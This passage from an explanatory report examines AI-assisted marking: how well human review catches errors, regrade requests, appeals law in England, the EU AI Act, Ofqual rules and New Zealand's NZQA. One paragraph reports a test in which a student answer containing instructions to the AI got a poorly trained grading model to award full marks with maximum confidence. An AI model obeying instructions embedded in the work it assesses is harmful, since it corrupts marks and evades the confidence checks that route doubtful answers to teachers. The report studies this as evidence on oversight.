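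Sending an answer to a teacher also doesn't guarantee that its mark will be corrected. The replay compared the AI's marks with marks the teacher had already given, but in live use the teacher sees the AI's mark and the words that influenced it most. On the routed answers, that mark was exactly right only 34.5 per cent of the time, so the system shows teachers its suggestions on the very answers where they are least reliable. With a w of 0.5, a teacher would leave half of each large error in place. Hiding the suggested mark until the teacher had entered one would avoid this with little extra work, since the teacher has to read these answers anyway.

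Some systems send far more work to people. The Saudi study describes a calculus exam at ETH Zürich in which cautious confidence limits raised agreement between the AI and teaching assistants from an R² of 0.85 to 0.95, but left people to mark about 70 per cent of the items. The Saudi system flagged 46 of 60 papers, mainly because one rule flagged any total within two marks of a grade boundary (10, 14 or 17), which covers every total from 8 to 19. Flagging so many papers doesn't help the lecturer find the wrong marks.

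Students can also exploit a model's misplaced confidence. When Raikote and colleagues tested answers that contained instructions to the AI, a version of the model with too little training on the course gave full marks to an answer that simply asked for them. It did so with maximum confidence, so no confidence threshold would have sent the answer to the teacher.

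## What happens to errors that the marker lets through

Once a teacher confirms a wrong mark, the student is often the only person with a reason to question it. A student who gets 56 may ask for a review if the work deserved 62, but almost certainly won't if it deserved 50.

### Regrade requests in political science classes

Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, report randomised trials in four American undergraduate courses, with 271 students and 3,080 short answers. For each question, the instructor graded and commented on about ten randomly chosen answers. GPT-4 then graded the rest, 88 per cent of the total, using a prompt that contained these examples, the question and the grading criteria. The researchers don't describe anyone approving each AI grade before the student saw it. Students could ask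 a person to regrade any answer, so the students themselves were probably the main check on grading errors.

About 43 answers, or 1.41 per cent, drew requests. Requests were 0.93 percentage points more common when a person had graded the answer, which implies rates of roughly 2.2 per cent for human grading and 1.3 per cent for the AI. Heinrich and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.16 points for this difference, which looks too small. People graded only about 370 answers, so about eight of those drew requests. With so few, the standard error should be nearer 0.8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

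No student complained of getting too many marks. Students had nothing to gain by complaining, and some probably hadn't noticed the error. A regrade could also lower the grade, which discouraged speculative requests but may also have deterred students who were only fairly sure they deserved more. Heinrich and colleagues add that students at this university rarely contest grades.

A low regrade rate can therefore come from generous grading as well as from accurate grading. Suppose two graders each grade 1,000 answers, one under-marked student in ten asks for a regrade, and every regrade corrects the mark:

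| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks too low | 100 | 40 |
| Marks too high | 100 | 240 |
| Regrade requests | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong marks left after regrading | 190 | 276 |

Grader B gets fewer than half as many requests but makes more mistakes. A student may also accept a wrong explanation of why an answer lost marks if it is fluent, just as the tutors at Carnegie Mellon accepted the AI's mistakes more often when it gave reasons.

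Only one regrade request in the trials had much effect, and it arose because a person made a mistake copying and pasting GPT-4's output. This is reassuring if the regrading was independent. If the regraders could see the original grade and comments, they may have confirmed some wrong grades, for the same reasons that examiners agree more in sighted marking.

Heinrich and colleagues also tested how well students' other scores predicted their score on a given answer. This is a better test of accuracy because marks that are too high also affect it. Across all the classes, AI grades followed students' other scores about as closely as human grades did, although the results differed between classes. But most of the other short answers had AI grades too. If GPT-4 gives higher marks to a student's writing style, it will tend to do so in every answer, which makes its grades look more consistent. The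 test also can't detect an AI that gives everyone two marks too many. To measure accuracy, instructors would have to mark a random sample of the answers blind, including those that nobody contested.

Marks that are too high can also harm students. A student who gets full marks for an answer that confuses a tariff with a quota has no reason to look the terms up. Heinrich and colleagues expect their detailed comments to reduce this problem, but comments from the same model may repeat the mistake.

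### Appeals and academic judgement

In England and Wales, a student who is unhappy with a university's response to an appeal can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement, which the OIA defines as a matter on which "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". It can consider the facts and whether the procedure was fair. So a student can complain that the university added up the marks wrongly, but not that an essay given 58 deserved 62.

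In *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, October 2026), Jim Dickinson argues that AI marking may weaken this protection, which depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Whether that happened is a question of fact, so if an AI suggests 58 and the academic approves it, the student can ask who or what decided the mark. Universities usually answer that an academic checks the mark and signs it off. Dickinson replies that a suggested mark becomes the default, and that the AI saves time only if the academic doesn't really redo the thinking. He argues that the mark is then no longer the academic's own judgement.

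The OIA has handled a related complaint from an MBA student who claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied this, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than the result of a detection tool. A marker's account would help the university less if its procedure had AI mark the work first.

Dickinson's argument is strong where the academic approves a mark without reading the essay, but weaker where they read it and move partway towards the AI's mark. Second examiners are also influenced by a colleague's mark, but they can still form their own view. AI can also save time without influencing the mark, for example by drafting comments after the academic has decided it.

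Hurried marking raises the same problem without AI. In an earlier article on Wonkhe, academics complain that their workload allows them 15 minutes to read, grade and comment on a 2,000-word essay. The writer imagines a judge telling a university that it needs to take more care than that if it wants to rely on academic judgement.

The software's records could matter a great deal in a dispute about AI marking. If the academic entered a mark before seeing the AI's, that would be good evidence of an independent view. A log showing that the academic approved 40 essays in 20 minutes would help the student. More is at stake when a mark is too low. Teachers in the Greek experiment corrected such marks less when they believed an AI had given them.

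### The case for AI with a human final decision

Supporters of AI assistance point out that academics also make mistakes when they mark alone, especially late in a pile of scripts. Sarpong, in *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, argues that academics who review and refine an AI's critiques can mark more rigorously than anyone can sustain by hand. He doesn't expect this to save much time, so Dickinson's objection that the savings come from skipping the thinking doesn't refute his argument. But he describes academics spot-checking the more complex parts, which is less than a full review.

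The marking workload is heavy. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that reading 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words on each comes to 85,000 words, nearly the length of *1984*. But he warns that students lose the benefit of their instructor's expertise if the instructor barely engages with AI-drafted feedback, and that they may distrust the marks. Under guidance from Queen Mary University of London, AI can draft feedback on essays and other open-ended work but shouldn't be the final marker.

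Heinrich and colleagues argue that AI grading is also easier to inspect, because anyone can rerun the same prompt on the same answer without knowing who wrote it. This could help with an appeal, though the second run may give a different mark. The AI's explanation is less useful, because a university that passes it on to a student may not be giving the real reason for the mark. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exam regulator Ofqual, warns that a model's explanation doesn't necessarily match the process that produced its mark.

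The weighted-average model supports Sarpong for coursework with a single marker, because even a moderately accurate AI can make marks more accurate on average. Students whose marks become less accurate still need a way to challenge them.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes". A marking tool is still on the list if a teacher makes the final decision. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include those that propose grades for work counting towards a final evaluation.

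The Commission makes an exception for software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's past grading, provided a person investigates them and the software doesn't change any grades. An alert that compares the teacher's mark with the AI's own mark is harder to classify, because the AI has also evaluated the student's work.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

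Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, which suggests that having someone click "approve" isn't enough. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch, or require anyone to test them with wrong suggestions. People must be able to review an AI's marks, though nobody has to show directly that their review works. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the article has no equivalent rule for marks. Awareness of a bias is also weak protection, judging by the markers whom Hughes and colleagues warned about the contrast effect.

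These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them by 16 months. The reasons given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for enforcing the Act.

The same regulation weakened the existing duty on organisations that use AI, from ensuring their staff's AI literacy to taking measures to support its development. A school could probably meet this duty with a training course, even if its teachers were no better at catching wrong marks afterwards.

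### What England's exam regulator requires

Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work in the qualifications it regulates. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who marks work or reviews marking. This definition alone requires only that a human be involved. Ofqual's general conditions also require assessors to apply the criteria accurately and consistently, so a human's approval wouldn't excuse bad marking. But this requirement covers marking as a whole and doesn't test how well people catch an AI's errors.

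*Using AI with confidence*, guidance from the awarding body NCFE, is more specific about what assessors must do. They must review every submission in full, evaluate the AI's output critically and remain accountable for the marks. These instructions are sensible, but a confirmed mark doesn't show whether the assessor followed them.

Williamson comes closest to asking for evidence that human review works. If AI does the marking and people check a sample, she writes, exam boards need to keep monitoring how well the checking works. If people review every AI mark, she sees a risk of anchoring or uncritical review and no gain in efficiency. Having a person and an AI mark in parallel avoids the anchoring. Her working paper offers observations, not regulations, and does not say how much monitoring would count as meaningful human oversight.

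She also asks whether humans should re-mark every response after finding one inappropriate AI mark that has no satisfactory explanation. Universities face a similar question when students appeal. If an AI wrongly rejects a valid method in one script, it has probably done the same in others. Correcting only the mark of the student who complained would leave the other affected marks too low.

### The dispute over AI marking in New Zealand

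New Zealand already uses AI as the first marker in a national writing test. 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) reports that the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) planned to have people check at least 20,000 AI-marked items near the boundary between pass and fail, and to use the human mark if it differed from the AI's. With AI and other changes, schools got their results about a month sooner in 2025 than in 2024, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. This gives students who fail more time to prepare for their next attempt.

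Checking near the boundary targets scores that a small error could move across it. It doesn't protect a student who deserves to pass but is scored far below the boundary by the AI. Such large errors seem to be uncommon. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research, which reviewed the system for NZQA, found that 84.5 per cent of the AI's total scores in May 2026 were within one point of the human score. It also found that the AI treated students equitably across gender, ethnicity and socio-economic indicators.

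NZQA has therefore gone further than a rule that only puts a person in the process, by commissioning and publishing evidence about the AI's marks. But that evidence measures how closely the AI agrees with people, not how many of its errors the human checkers catch. NZQA doesn't say in its summary whether the human markers had seen the AI's scores. If they had, the agreement would look better than it really was.

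The dispute is mainly about extending AI marking to other work. In August 2025 the education minister said NZQA was confident that AI could mark almost all assessments by 2028. The secondary teachers' union, the PPTA, was unconvinced (Newstalk ZB, *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments*, 2025). Amos, a critic of the education ministry's guidance on AI, said AI shouldn't replace classroom teachers in marking and warned of "huge risks" in treating it as the answer to assessment (RNZ, 2025).

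The minister, Erica Stanford, later suggested that AI could mark all internal and external assessments by 2030. Cunningham reports that new guidance nevertheless discourages teachers from using AI for internal marking, which the union's president, Chris Abercrombie, finds confusing. The union wants to know how AI could accurately assess films or drama performances, and another critic asks how anyone will validate the results. Neither question can be answered from the writing test's figures because, as Williamson argues, evidence for AI marking must come from the particular qualification and the students who take it.
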